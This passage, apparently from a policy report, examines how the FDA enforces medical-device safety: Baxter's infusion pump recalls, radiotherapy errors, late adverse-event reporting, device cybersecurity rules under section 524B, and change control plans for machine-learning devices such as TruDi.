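According to Dickinson, the FDA typically seeks a consent decree when a cooperative company makes "necessary" products but cannot fix its manufacturing. Withdrawing a faulty device protects patients only if they have something better to use instead. If a hospital suddenly loses its infusion pumps, nurses must regulate powerful drugs by hand, which may well be more dangerous than a pump that occasionally stops. The FDA made a similar judgement in 1987, when it advised against routine use of the Therac-25 but not against all use. This reasoning has the awkward effect of giving some protection to manufacturers that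 have sold many devices.

### Baxter's Colleague pumps

This hesitation can last a long time, as it did with Baxter Healthcare's Colleague infusion pumps. The FDA began working with Baxter on the pump's flaws in 1999, according to 24x7's *FDA Issues Statement on Baxter's Recall of Colleague Infusion Pumps*. Several Class I recalls followed for problems including swelling batteries and pumps that switched off unintentionally. The rule at issue was again the quality regulation, which required Baxter to find the causes of such faults and correct them.

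In 2005 the government sued to seize infusion pumps, in a case titled "U.S. v. 7,140 boxes of infusion pump". In June 2006 Baxter signed a consent decree and agreed to stop making and distributing all Colleague models in the United States until it corrected its manufacturing (FDAnews, *Baxter Healthcare Signs Consent Decree for cGMP Violations in Making Infusion Pumps*, 2006). The decree also gave Baxter 20 days to submit a plan for repairing the pumps that hospitals already had.

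Baxter tried several rounds of upgrades over the next four years, without success. In April 2010 it proposed to begin the next round in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA refused. On 30 April it ordered the company to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in use in the United States, perhaps 200,000, and to give customers a refund or a replacement. Baxter expected the recall to cost $400 million to $600 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010). Baxter's chief executive, Bob Parkinson, conceded that the situation had "languished far beyond what it should have".

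As Shapiro explained in *It's Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall* (2010), the FDA's order rested on the 2006 decree, not on the recall power that Congress had given the agency in 1990. Baxter had agreed in advance that the FDA could take whatever action it thought appropriate, so the agency did not have to start a new legal process. The FDA (2010) issued its final order on 13 July, less than eleven weeks after its first letter.

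Because hospitals still needed pumps, the FDA let them keep using Baxter's while they arranged replacements, and the final order gave Baxter until July 2012 to finish the recall. The seizure came about six years after officials first got involved, the ordered recall after eleven, and the deadline for removing the last pump after thirteen. For most of that time, the FDA knew what was wrong and was waiting for Baxter to fix it.

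### An argument that the pump is safe

Manufacturers other than Baxter also had problems. According to NS Medical Devices, the FDA had received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps over five years, including more than 500 deaths, and pumps had been recalled 87 times between 2005 and 2009. A report does not prove that the pump caused the injury, but the recalls came from many companies, and the FDA concluded that the designs were often at fault. In some pumps, for example, a worn or badly designed key registered one press as two.

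On 23 April 2010, a week before its letter to Baxter, the FDA announced an initiative on infusion pumps. Its main new demand was that each manufacturer provide an assurance case, a structured argument that the device is safe enough for its intended use, with evidence for every step. The FDA made this request in draft guidance on 510(k) submissions, which it finalized in December 2014. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries had used similar documents, often called safety cases, for years.

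An assurance case begins with a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its pump will not deliver a dangerous dose because of a mistake at the keypad. Its argument is that several safeguards stand between a wrong number and the patient. An invented example might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
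|---|---|---|
| One press of a key registers once. | Results of 100,000 test presses | Did the company test old keypads, or only new ones? |
| The nurse will notice a wrong rate before starting the pump. | Trials with nurses in a mock ward | Were the nurses as busy as they would be on a real night shift? |
| The pump refuses a rate above the limit for the drug. | Tests at and just above every limit | What happens if the hospital enters the wrong limit? |
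| A separate sensor stops the pump if the drug flows too fast. | Tests with deliberately faulty software | Does the sensor depend on the same software? |

The last column is the main advantage over a pile of test reports, because the reviewer can see what each test is supposed to prove and look for gaps. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 would have been much harder to defend in this form, because the company would have had to claim in writing that its software contained no dangerous errors and list almost no evidence for that claim.

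The method's weakness is that the manufacturer writes the case, and people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find that it is. Leveson has made this objection and would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. She got some support from a 2009 British inquiry into a Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

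The guidance was not binding, and it applied only to new and modified pumps. Recent recall data do not suggest that the problem has gone away. GAO counted 350 Class I recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, of which 84 were for general hospital and personal-use devices. That group includes infusion pumps but also many other products, so the figure is little help in judging whether assurance cases made new pumps safer.

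### Radiotherapy in the newspapers

In January 2010 The New York Times began a series on radiation injuries. One article described Scott Jerome-Parks, a patient with tongue cancer at a Manhattan hospital in 2005. A computer crashed several times while a physicist was saving a revised treatment plan. The metal leaves that should have shaped the beam then stayed wide open through three treatments, and Jerome-Parks received about seven times the prescribed dose. He died in 2007. In a second New York case, staff treated a woman with breast cancer for weeks without the metal wedge meant to weaken the beam. In both cases the screen showed the equipment's true position, but nobody acted on it.

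The newspaper found 621 radiotherapy mistakes in New York State's records for 2001 to 2008. Most did not cause serious injury, and 621 is small compared with the number of treatments given. But New York kept unusually thorough records, and most of the country had no comparable count.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on medical radiation on 26 February 2010, and Jerome-Parks's father testified. On 8 April the FDA wrote to manufacturers of radiotherapy equipment. It had reviewed more than 1,000 problem reports from the previous ten years, many involving software. It called the manufacturers to a public meeting in June to discuss better safeguards, and it stopped letting outside reviewers handle 510(k) submissions for these machines.

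The existing rules were the quality regulation and the reporting duty that the 1990 Act had placed on hospitals. The agency had its first general warning by 2001, when it told radiotherapy clinics after the Panama accident to verify treatment plans independently. In 2010 it changed its review of future machines, but it does not appear to have ordered any manufacturer to alter the machines in these two cases. It also had little authority over the staff who ran the machines. States license radiation therapists, and a federal bill to set minimum qualifications for them never became law.

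### Late reports and hidden ones

The FDA held the radiotherapy reports for up to ten years before reviewing them together. Other reports reached the FDA but not the public. For about two decades, the agency let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead of reporting each case separately. This was meant to reduce repetitive paperwork, but the summaries went into an internal database that doctors and researchers could not search. Kaiser Health News revealed the extent of this in March 2019. For surgical staplers, the public database held fewer than 100 reports from 2016, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme that year and released about 5.7 million past reports.

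Manufacturers also send many individual reports late. They generally have 30 days after learning of an event to report it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the first report of each event that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. The sample contained about 4.4 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers, including 13,587 of deaths and about 1.55 million of injuries.

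| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0 percent |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5 percent |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1 percent |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5 percent |

About 600,000 reports were certainly late, two thirds of them by more than five months. Among reports with usable dates, 84 percent arrived on time. The overall record depends a good deal on the reports without dates, and a manufacturer with something to hide has little reason to fill in the date carefully. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, according to MedTech Dive, so the FDA could reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few companies.

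The study could measure only reports that eventually arrived. GAO's audit of hospitals in the 1980s could also count problems that were never reported, because it started from the hospitals, and it found that less than 1 percent of device problems reached the FDA. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on that scale. More than 95 percent of the reports in the public database come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. An editorial published with the study argued that the FDA needs to look for harm itself, using data from routine medical care. The BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes the editorial's conclusion that such active surveillance is "essential".

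### Recalls in GAO's 2025 audit

In December 2025 GAO published an audit of how the FDA oversees recalls. Two senators had asked for it after Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing devices. Since 2021 the FDA has received over 500 reports of deaths associated with the devices, though such reports do not establish the cause. GAO analysed FDA records of 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It also interviewed FDA officials and ten groups representing hospitals, doctors, patients, manufacturers and other specialists, whose opinions may not be typical.

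Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96 percent of the recalls. The FDA identified it in 145 cases, formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has used its power to order recalls only four times since 1990, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfectant, and not at all since 1992.

The FDA is supposed to close a recall within three months after the manufacturer finishes it. GAO found that the agency took longer in 74 percent of cases, even though GAO counted three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months. For the most serious recalls, the average was 263 business days. Much of this delay is administrative, and patients may be using a repaired device while the recall is still officially open. It is more worrying that officials often did not read manufacturers' progress reports or check in person whether hospitals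 had received the recall notice, even though these steps show whether a recall is working.

One of GAO's examples shows how slowly a fairly simple case can move. In 2023 an FDA investigator found that a company's warming blanket had burned patients and that the company had not reported it. FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024. The company began a recall that December, and it was still open in July 2025.

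### Why enforcement came late

Lack of staff explains much of what GAO found. The FDA receives 2 to 4 million adverse event reports a year, and officials told GAO that they prioritize the most serious recalls and the early stages of each recall. The office that handles recalls was hiring three more people and had contracted for a fourth when a federal hiring freeze began in early 2025, and it lost all four. But a shortage of inspectors doesn't explain the Multidata case, in which inspectors came repeatedly and found violations each time, or the eleven years the agency spent on Baxter's pumps.

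Legal procedure is a somewhat better explanation for those cases. Before the FDA can require a recall under the 1990 Act, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, order the company to stop distribution and notify users, and offer it a hearing. Officials told GAO that this takes a lot of time and staff. The FDA also cannot make a manufacturer change its plan for a voluntary recall, even if officials think it should warn patients directly or remove a device instead of rewriting the instructions. GAO recommended that the health department consider seeking more authority, and the department said it would.

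The four ordered recalls can be read more favourably, because companies nearly always act before the FDA has to compel them, and the threat of an order may be one reason. That explanation is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect and a fault it can fix. It fits Baxter less well, since Baxter cooperated for years without producing a pump that worked. The FDA then moved from first letter to final order in under eleven weeks because a court decree had already settled its authority. Obtaining the decree and then deciding to use it had taken much longer.

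Dependence on manufacturers' own reports matters most before the regulator knows there is a problem. It is probably why the burns from the warming blanket went unnoticed. It mattered less in the Panama case because the accident became public through the IAEA within weeks of its discovery, even though Multidata failed to report it promptly.

Political pressure has pushed both for and against enforcement. The FDA's letter to radiotherapy manufacturers, its pump initiative and its order to Baxter all came within about three weeks in April 2010, shortly after the newspaper series and the hearing. The timing suggests that public attention helped, at least with radiotherapy. But the agency's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, had promised faster enforcement the previous August, and the trouble with Baxter was long-standing. Pressure against enforcement is harder to document because an agency rarely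 records why it didn't pursue a matter, but it is easier to see in budgets. Senator Richard Durbin, who had asked for the 2025 audit, blamed "drastic staffing cuts" for the harm it described, according to ProPublica. Durbin was a political opponent of the administration that made the cuts, and most of the recalls in the audit began before they did. Still, the hiring freeze was a political decision, and it left the FDA with fewer people to check whether recalls were working.

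## Device cybersecurity: rules prompted by demonstrations, 2008 to 2026

The device rules described so far followed injuries to patients, or recalls of products that could have injured them. The cybersecurity rules are the best candidate for an exception. In 2008 researchers showed that they could take control of a defibrillator by radio. When Congress made device security a legal requirement in December 2022, the FDA had not announced any case of an attacker injuring a patient through a device.

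### A defibrillator and three insulin pumps

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it when its rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust the device by radio, which spares the patient an operation. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested one model that had been on the US market since 2003. In a laboratory, they used general-purpose radio equipment to read the patient's name and diagnosis from the device's unencrypted signals, change its treatment settings and make it deliver a shock. They also found they could keep it communicating indefinitely, which might drain its battery.

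The researchers acknowledged that they had studied only one device, from a few centimetres away, and that they knew of no attack that had harmed a patient with an implant. They left out details that would have let a reader copy their attacks. They also built prototype defences, including one that drew its power from the incoming radio signal and warned the patient with a sound. Team member William Maisel, a cardiologist, had chaired an FDA advisory panel on heart devices, which probably made the work harder to dismiss as a stunt.

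Three demonstrations on insulin pumps followed, according to GAO's 2012 report on device security. An academic team stopped a pump from working properly in 2010, and in 2011 two security experts separately changed how much insulin a pump delivered. One demonstration worked from 100 feet away and another from about 300. None of the three involved patients.

### Guidance and warnings, 2012 to 2016

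Three members of Congress asked GAO for that report because of the demonstrations, according to the House committee staff's *GAO Medical Implants Backgrounder* (2012). GAO examined how the FDA had reviewed changes to the defibrillator in 2001 and to one of the insulin pumps in 2006. Both devices had gone through premarket approval. The FDA had considered accidental threats, such as radio interference, in four of the eight security areas GAO checked. It had not considered deliberate attacks in any of them, and it told GAO that until recently it had not thought such attacks were realistic. Two reviews are too few to represent the whole programme, but researchers had since shown that both devices were open to attack.

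The FDA had already given security some attention, issuing guidance in 2005 on fixing security flaws in networked devices that contained off-the-shelf software. The demonstrations also raised the possibility that someone might target a particular patient's device.

The FDA issued a general alert to manufacturers and hospitals in June 2013. By then malware had infected or disabled some networked devices, according to the FDA news release that beSpacific reproduced. In 2014 the FDA published guidance on device security for companies applying to sell new devices. The guidance was nine pages long, according to RAPS, and like all guidance it was not binding.

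The first warnings about named products came from outside the industry. *Cybersecurity*, the FDA's web page of alerts, records that the agency and the manufacturer, Hospira, learned of weaknesses in two infusion pump systems after an independent researcher published them. The FDA warned about them on 13 May 2015. On 31 July, Hospira and a researcher confirmed that someone could reach another of the company's pumps, the Symbiq, through a hospital's network.

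In December 2016 the FDA issued guidance for devices already in use. If a security flaw created an unacceptable risk to patients, the manufacturer was to tell users within 30 days of learning about it and distribute a fix within 60. The FDA added that it might treat a device as violating the law if the manufacturer left such a flaw unrepaired.

### A bet against St. Jude

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical were open to attack. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec, the security company that supplied the findings, stood to share in the profits. St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation.

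On 9 January 2017 the FDA issued a safety notice confirming weaknesses in St. Jude's implants and in the transmitter patients kept at home. Abbott, which had just bought the company, released a software update for the pacemakers in August 2017 and another for other implants in April 2018, some 20 months after Muddy Waters went public. These dates show how slowly a fix can reach an implanted device, though Abbott did not necessarily miss a deadline, because the 60-day target in the FDA's guidance applied only to the most serious risks.

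The case was unusual because Muddy Waters could make money from the manufacturer's embarrassment, whereas a security researcher normally gains little from it. This also gave Muddy Waters a reason to exaggerate, and patients had to learn about their implants from a document written to move a share price. The FDA's confirmation therefore mattered a great deal, because the agency had no position in the shares.

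### What section 524B requires

Until 2023 the FDA could ask companies for security information, but Won and Shapiro (2023) wrote in *It's the Law Now* that its legal authority to insist had been questionable, especially for 510(k) clearance. That process requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device had no protection against attack, a new device without it might well meet that requirement.

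Congress dealt with this by including a bill called the PATCH Act in a large spending law, which the president signed on 29 December 2022 (Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes advice on cybersecurity info to include in device submissions* (2023) traces the connection). It added section 524B to the device law. The section applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company applying to sell one must do the following:

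- Submit a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after the device is on sale, including a way to coordinate the disclosure of flaws.
- Design and maintain the device under processes that give reasonable assurance of its security. The company must issue regular updates for known unacceptable flaws, and a faster fix for any critical flaw that could cause an uncontrolled risk.
- Give the FDA a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the device, including any that the company bought or took from open sources.

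A flaw discovered in Log4j in December 2021 shows why the list is useful. Log4j is free software that programmers had built into a huge number of products, including medical devices. The FDA asked manufacturers to assess whether they were affected. Manufacturers can answer that question quickly if they have an accurate list, but otherwise they may have to search through their own code and their suppliers' products.

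The requirements took effect on 29 March 2023, but the FDA (2023) said that until 1 October it would generally not refuse an application just because the required information was missing, and would work with the company instead. Enforcement therefore lagged by about six months, half as long as for design controls.

The FDA could move this quickly because a company needs its permission to sell a new device. To enforce section 524B before a device goes on sale, officials only have to decline an incomplete application. They don't have to inspect a factory, go to court or worry about taking a device away from patients, all of which delayed the FDA's action against Multidata and Baxter. The FDA largely loses this advantage once the device is on sale. If a company then neglects the updates it promised, the FDA has to use its slower methods.

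There is little public evidence on how well companies comply. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the agency puts an electronic 510(k) submission on hold if the security section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments, but it does not give the number of submissions held. Even that number would show only whether companies had sent the right documents, not whether they followed the plans in them.

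In 2018, before the law passed, the health department's inspector general found serious deficiencies in how the FDA handled security problems in devices already on sale, and said the FDA had not adequately tested its emergency response. According to Citeline's *Gaps Remain In US FDA's Response Procedures For Cybersecurity Events, OIG Says*, the FDA's top device security official called the findings "incomplete and inaccurate".

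The FDA issued its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), in February of that year. It replaced a June 2025 version, which was the first to set out in full how the agency interprets section 524B. NSF (2026) explains that the new edition adds no new technical requirements and mainly updates references to match the new quality regulation. Congress also let the FDA add binding requirements by regulation. Won and Shapiro expected this to take many years, if it happened at all. According to Espinosa, who runs a device security consultancy, the FDA had issued no such regulation by mid-2026.

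### Had an attacker injured anyone?

The table gives what was publicly known about deliberate attacks when each step was taken.

| Date | Step | What was known about attacks on devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Defibrillator demonstration | The researchers knew of no patient harmed by an attack. |
| August 2012 | GAO's report | No documented attack on such devices outside a controlled setting. |
| June 2013 | FDA's general alert | Malware had infected or disabled some devices. The FDA knew of no injury and no deliberate targeting of a particular device. |
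| 2014 | Guidance for new devices | No injury announced since the 2013 alert. |
| May and July 2015 | Hospira warnings | No known injury or deliberate targeting. |
| December 2016 | Guidance for devices in use | No known injury in any FDA alert up to then. |
| January 2017 | St. Jude notice | No known injury or deliberate targeting. |
| December 2022 | Section 524B | No known injury in any FDA alert up to then. In 2017 ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, had affected devices from at least two manufacturers. |
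| October 2023 | FDA starts refusing incomplete applications | The same. GAO called incidents affecting devices uncommon that December. |

The FDA's list of alerts has since grown to include a January 2025 warning about patient monitors, again with no known injury.

We can be fairly certain that nobody had confirmed such an injury, but much less certain that none had occurred. The FDA learns about injuries mostly from adverse event reports, and GAO warned in 2012 that the people who file them might not recognise a security problem. If someone secretly changed the dose on an infusion pump, the hospital would probably suspect a nurse's mistake or an ordinary fault. GAO's audit in the 1980s had also shown that most device problems in hospitals never reached the FDA. A large attack would be harder to miss, particularly if criminals announced it to demand money. The record is therefore better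 evidence against mass injury than against a single concealed attack.

Control Global's *Medical device control system cyber incidents have injured and killed people* disagrees with the usual account. It cites a pump that could stop when it reconnected because an old "stop" command was still waiting, which led to two reported injuries, and a calibration error in spine surgery equipment, which led to eight. But these were unintended faults. If they count as cyber incidents, the Therac-25 overdoses probably do too, and the term no longer distinguishes attacks from bugs.

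Section 524B appears to have been an anticipatory rule for the harm that the researchers demonstrated, in which an attacker alters a device to hurt its user. It was not anticipatory for disruption by malware, which had already begun, although no confirmed injury had come from a device.

### How a demonstration can replace an accident

Manufacturers often deny at first that a failure is possible, and a repeatable demonstration can settle the question. AECL told the hospital at Tyler that an overdose was impossible, and changed its position only after the physicist Fritz Hager had learned to produce Malfunction 54 at will. Two patients had already received fatal doses by then, whereas the defibrillator researchers made their demonstration without involving a patient.

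Demonstrations are especially persuasive about security. The Tyler fault needed such unusual timing that AECL could point to thousands of hours of safe treatment. An attacker can create such rare conditions on purpose, as often as necessary, so years of safe use are very weak evidence that a device would withstand an attack.

The demonstrations also changed when the FDA was willing to act. In June 2019 it recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps with better-protected models, although it knew of no injury from an attack. By contrast, it had advised hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25 only after six overdoses.

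The main objection is that demonstrating an attack is possible doesn't show how likely it is. Device makers told GAO that the demonstrations should not overshadow their products' benefits, which is a reasonable concern because a frightened patient might refuse a defibrillator. Security measures can also be dangerous. Encryption drains the battery, which may require surgery to replace, and a strict access check could lock out an emergency doctor who needs to adjust a pacemaker.

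These are good reasons not to ban a device after every successful laboratory attack, and to start with flexible guidance, as the FDA did. They don't explain very well why a binding law took almost fifteen years. Section 524B requires a plan, sound processes with updates, and a list of components, but not encryption or any other particular safeguard. Congress could have required much the same in 2012.

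It is also hard to know how much the demonstrations contributed to the law. Their influence on the earlier steps is well documented, since members of Congress requested GAO's report because of them and the FDA issued its Hospira and St. Jude warnings after outsiders published their findings. By 2022, however, legislators had also seen years of attacks on hospitals. The demonstrations probably put device security on the government's agenda and shaped what it asked of manufacturers, while the hospital attacks made a law easier to pass. If so, demonstrations prompted the government to act without an injured patient, but the binding rule may still have depended on the harm from the hospital attacks.

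### Older devices and other gaps

Section 524B does not apply to a device submitted for review before 29 March 2023, unless the manufacturer later makes a change that requires a new application. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023) gives the example of an MRI scanner that a hospital may still be using decades after the FDA reviewed it, when its manufacturer no longer provides security updates. The FDA generally does not regulate how hospitals use or maintain such machines. A hospital can separate an old device from the rest of its network, pay for extra support if the manufacturer offers it, or buy a replacement.

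Many connected medical devices probably have security flaws. According to an FBI notice quoted by GAO, 53 percent of connected medical devices and other internet-connected equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. That figure includes non-medical equipment, and an attacker cannot necessarily use a known flaw to hurt a patient. Warnings alone may not do much about these flaws. Of the 19 organisations representing hospitals, clinicians and patients that GAO interviewed, eight said they or their members could have trouble understanding the government's alerts.

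Won and Shapiro read the section as also leaving out new devices that are exempt from 510(k) review, because their makers submit no application that could include a security plan.

The law also does not protect the companies that make the devices, so an attack on a manufacturer can keep even a secure pacemaker from reaching a hospital. *Boston Scientific says cyberattack has disrupted product manufacturing* (Zipp, 2026) reports that an attack in August 2026 disrupted the company's manufacturing and its ability to ship orders. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) counted at least ten device companies attacked that year, and some of the attacks affected patient care.

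## AI-enabled medical devices and changes approved in advance, 2018 to 2026

The spending law that made device security a legal requirement in December 2022 also added section 515C to the device law. This section lets a manufacturer change a device already on sale without the new review otherwise required, if the FDA authorised the change in advance. It covers any device that needs premarket approval or 510(k) clearance, but the FDA had developed the idea for devices that use artificial intelligence.

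### Why learned models are hard to review

The FDA reviews the version of a device that the manufacturer submits. If the manufacturer later wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. This works reasonably well for a pump whose design changes every few years.

Most AI devices use machine learning. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal values until it does well on examples, such as X-rays that doctors have labelled. They can retrain it whenever they have more examples, and each retraining may change its answers in ways that nobody can predict by reading the code.

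A model can also perform differently in each hospital, because patients, scanners and record-keeping differ. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, using images from three American hospitals. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random X-ray showing a collapsed lung above a random X-ray without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their model for the National Institutes of Health hospital in Maryland scored 0.835 on images from that hospital but 0.645 on images from a hospital in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 Boston images raised its Boston score to 0.883 but lowered its Maryland score to 0.691.

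Averaged across all six pairings of hospitals, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176. The researchers built these models and retrained them only on the new hospital's images, so a manufacturer that mixed old and new images would probably see a smaller drop at the original hospital. Still, the experiment shows why a single review is poorly suited to such software, because a model may work poorly in a new hospital without an update, and an update that helps one hospital may harm patients in another.

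### What a change control plan contains

The FDA's answer is the change control plan, which specifies the later changes a manufacturer may make without a new review. The agency proposed it in a discussion paper in April 2019, published draft guidance in April 2023 and issued the final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The current version is dated August 2025. In its account of this history, the agency cites the benefits of improving software with new data and mentions no accident. The plan was therefore anticipatory in timing, but it allowed manufacturers to make changes, whereas design controls and section 524B had imposed duties on them.

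Section 515C limits that permission. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot sell a poor product and promise to fix it later. A device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device it cited. Other manufacturers cannot claim equivalence to a version changed under a plan unless the FDA has separately cleared that version. This should slow the "equivalence creep" that critics complained of in the 1980s.

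The guidance divides a plan into three parts:

- **The changes allowed.** The company lists each change and the reason for it. It also says how often it expects to make updates, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use.
- **The protocol.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass mark before it sees any results, and keeps the test data away from the people and programs that train the model. If a new version fails, the company records the failure and does not release that version. It may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.
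- **The impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, including the risk of bias against some patients, and then of all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but a plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the device or stop its sale.

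### Retraining a program that checks feeding tubes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The agency uses letters as placeholders for the figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the original program detects 90 percent of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 12 percent of correctly placed ones. The company wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows a new version only if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays above 87 percent.

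A model can do well on a batch of test images by luck, so the company has to show that the true sensitivity, not just the measured figure, is very probably above the floor. If the model finds a share *p* of the misplaced tubes in *n* images that contain one, the lower end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval is roughly *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Misplaced tubes found | Measured sensitivity | Lower end of the interval | Result |
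|---|---|---|---|
| 905 of 1,000 | 90.5 percent | 88.7 percent | Passes |
| 880 of 1,000 | 88.0 percent | 86.0 percent | Fails, although the measured figure is above the floor |
| 181 of 200 | 90.5 percent | 86.4 percent | Fails, because there are too few images to be confident |

If the version in the top row also cuts false alarms from 12 to 9 percent, the company can release it without asking the FDA. The company updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and keeps a record. If the company also trained the program to detect collapsed lungs, it would need a new submission for that function, however accurate the program was.

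The FDA wants the company to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, because small losses could otherwise add up. Four updates that each lowered sensitivity by three percentage points would take it from 90 to 78 percent, even though each stayed within a three-point margin of the version before it.

A program can meet an overall floor and still perform badly at one hospital. If 900 of the 1,000 images came from hospitals where the program found 92 percent of misplaced tubes, and the other 100 from a hospital where it found 75 percent, the overall figure would be 90.3 percent and the program would pass. The FDA asks companies to use representative data and to explain how they will notice worse performance in particular groups of patients, but a company can miss problems in groups it doesn't think to check. The *JAMA* article *FDA Perspective on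 the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (January 2025) recommends repeated monitoring at each site after sale as a central part of developing medical AI.

### How AI devices reach the market

*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, a critique by a legal scholar (Kim, 2026), reports that the number of AI devices the FDA authorises each year rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Of the 1,247 devices in Kim's count, the FDA authorised 1,195 (96 percent) through 510(k) clearance. Only 16 were in Class III, the highest-risk class.

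Kim thinks the last figure is far too low for technology so new and hard to inspect. Of all the devices the FDA authorised from 2016 to 2024, excluding those exempt from review, 22 percent were in Class III. But many AI devices analyse an image for a doctor who makes the decision, while Class III includes implants that keep people alive, so some difference is reasonable.

Kim's stronger point is that the FDA classifies devices mainly by what they are for, with little attention to how they work. Software that analyses snoring is in the same class as software that looks for strokes. The Therac-25's product category also includes a clamp that immobilises a patient's head, and Kim reports that the category still has no special controls of its own. The five largest categories of AI device, which contain nearly half of all AI devices, have no special controls for AI.

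Manufacturers have also claimed that AI devices are equivalent to older products without AI, just as they claimed in the 1980s that computerized devices were equivalent to products without computers. In 2020, the FDA cleared a program that assesses breast density. Kim traced its chain of earlier devices back to 1991, where the agency's records ran out.

Until recently, few manufacturers reported retraining their models after authorisation. Wu and colleagues grouped FDA authorisations up to July 2023 into 416 separate AI devices. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them at least once, typically about 17 months after the previous authorisation. Most of these updates added functions or marketing claims, and only six devices reported retraining on new data. The true number may be higher, because another 22 reported unspecified changes to the model, and changes too small to need a new submission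 would not appear in the data. The figures predate the final guidance, so they describe the problem that change control plans should solve, not how well the plans work. Future studies of this kind may find even less retraining, because the plans are meant to avoid new submissions.

The public evidence that these devices work is thin. Kim cites one study in which only 3 percent of authorised AI devices disclosed a clinical trial. In another, over half of the validation studies did not even report the number of patients or images, and fewer than 2 percent of devices came with a published scientific study. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than they made public, but hospitals choosing a product cannot see it. Kim also cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for reading medical images, 70 of which performed worse on data from outside the development dataset. Performance fell by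 5 percent or less for about half of the systems, and by more than 20 percent for a few.

### Injuries during sinus surgery

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI in surgery. Its main example was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years.

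Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* reports that the problems included leaks of the fluid around the brain and skull punctures.

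Two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the AI in the TruDi system contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit described the product as "arguably safer before integrating changes in the software", according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use".

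Integra has an interest in saying so, but it is right about what an adverse event report can prove. Reports rose about ninefold, from roughly 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk per operation did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and a report may not show whether the surgeon was using the AI function when something went wrong. Kim notes that the FDA warns against using its database to calculate rates or establish causes.

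These weaknesses do not show that the device is safe. The true number of injuries could well be higher, since hospitals may not have reported them all. To find out whether the AI made surgery more dangerous, someone would have to compare injuries per operation before and after the change and check the records of what the system displayed.

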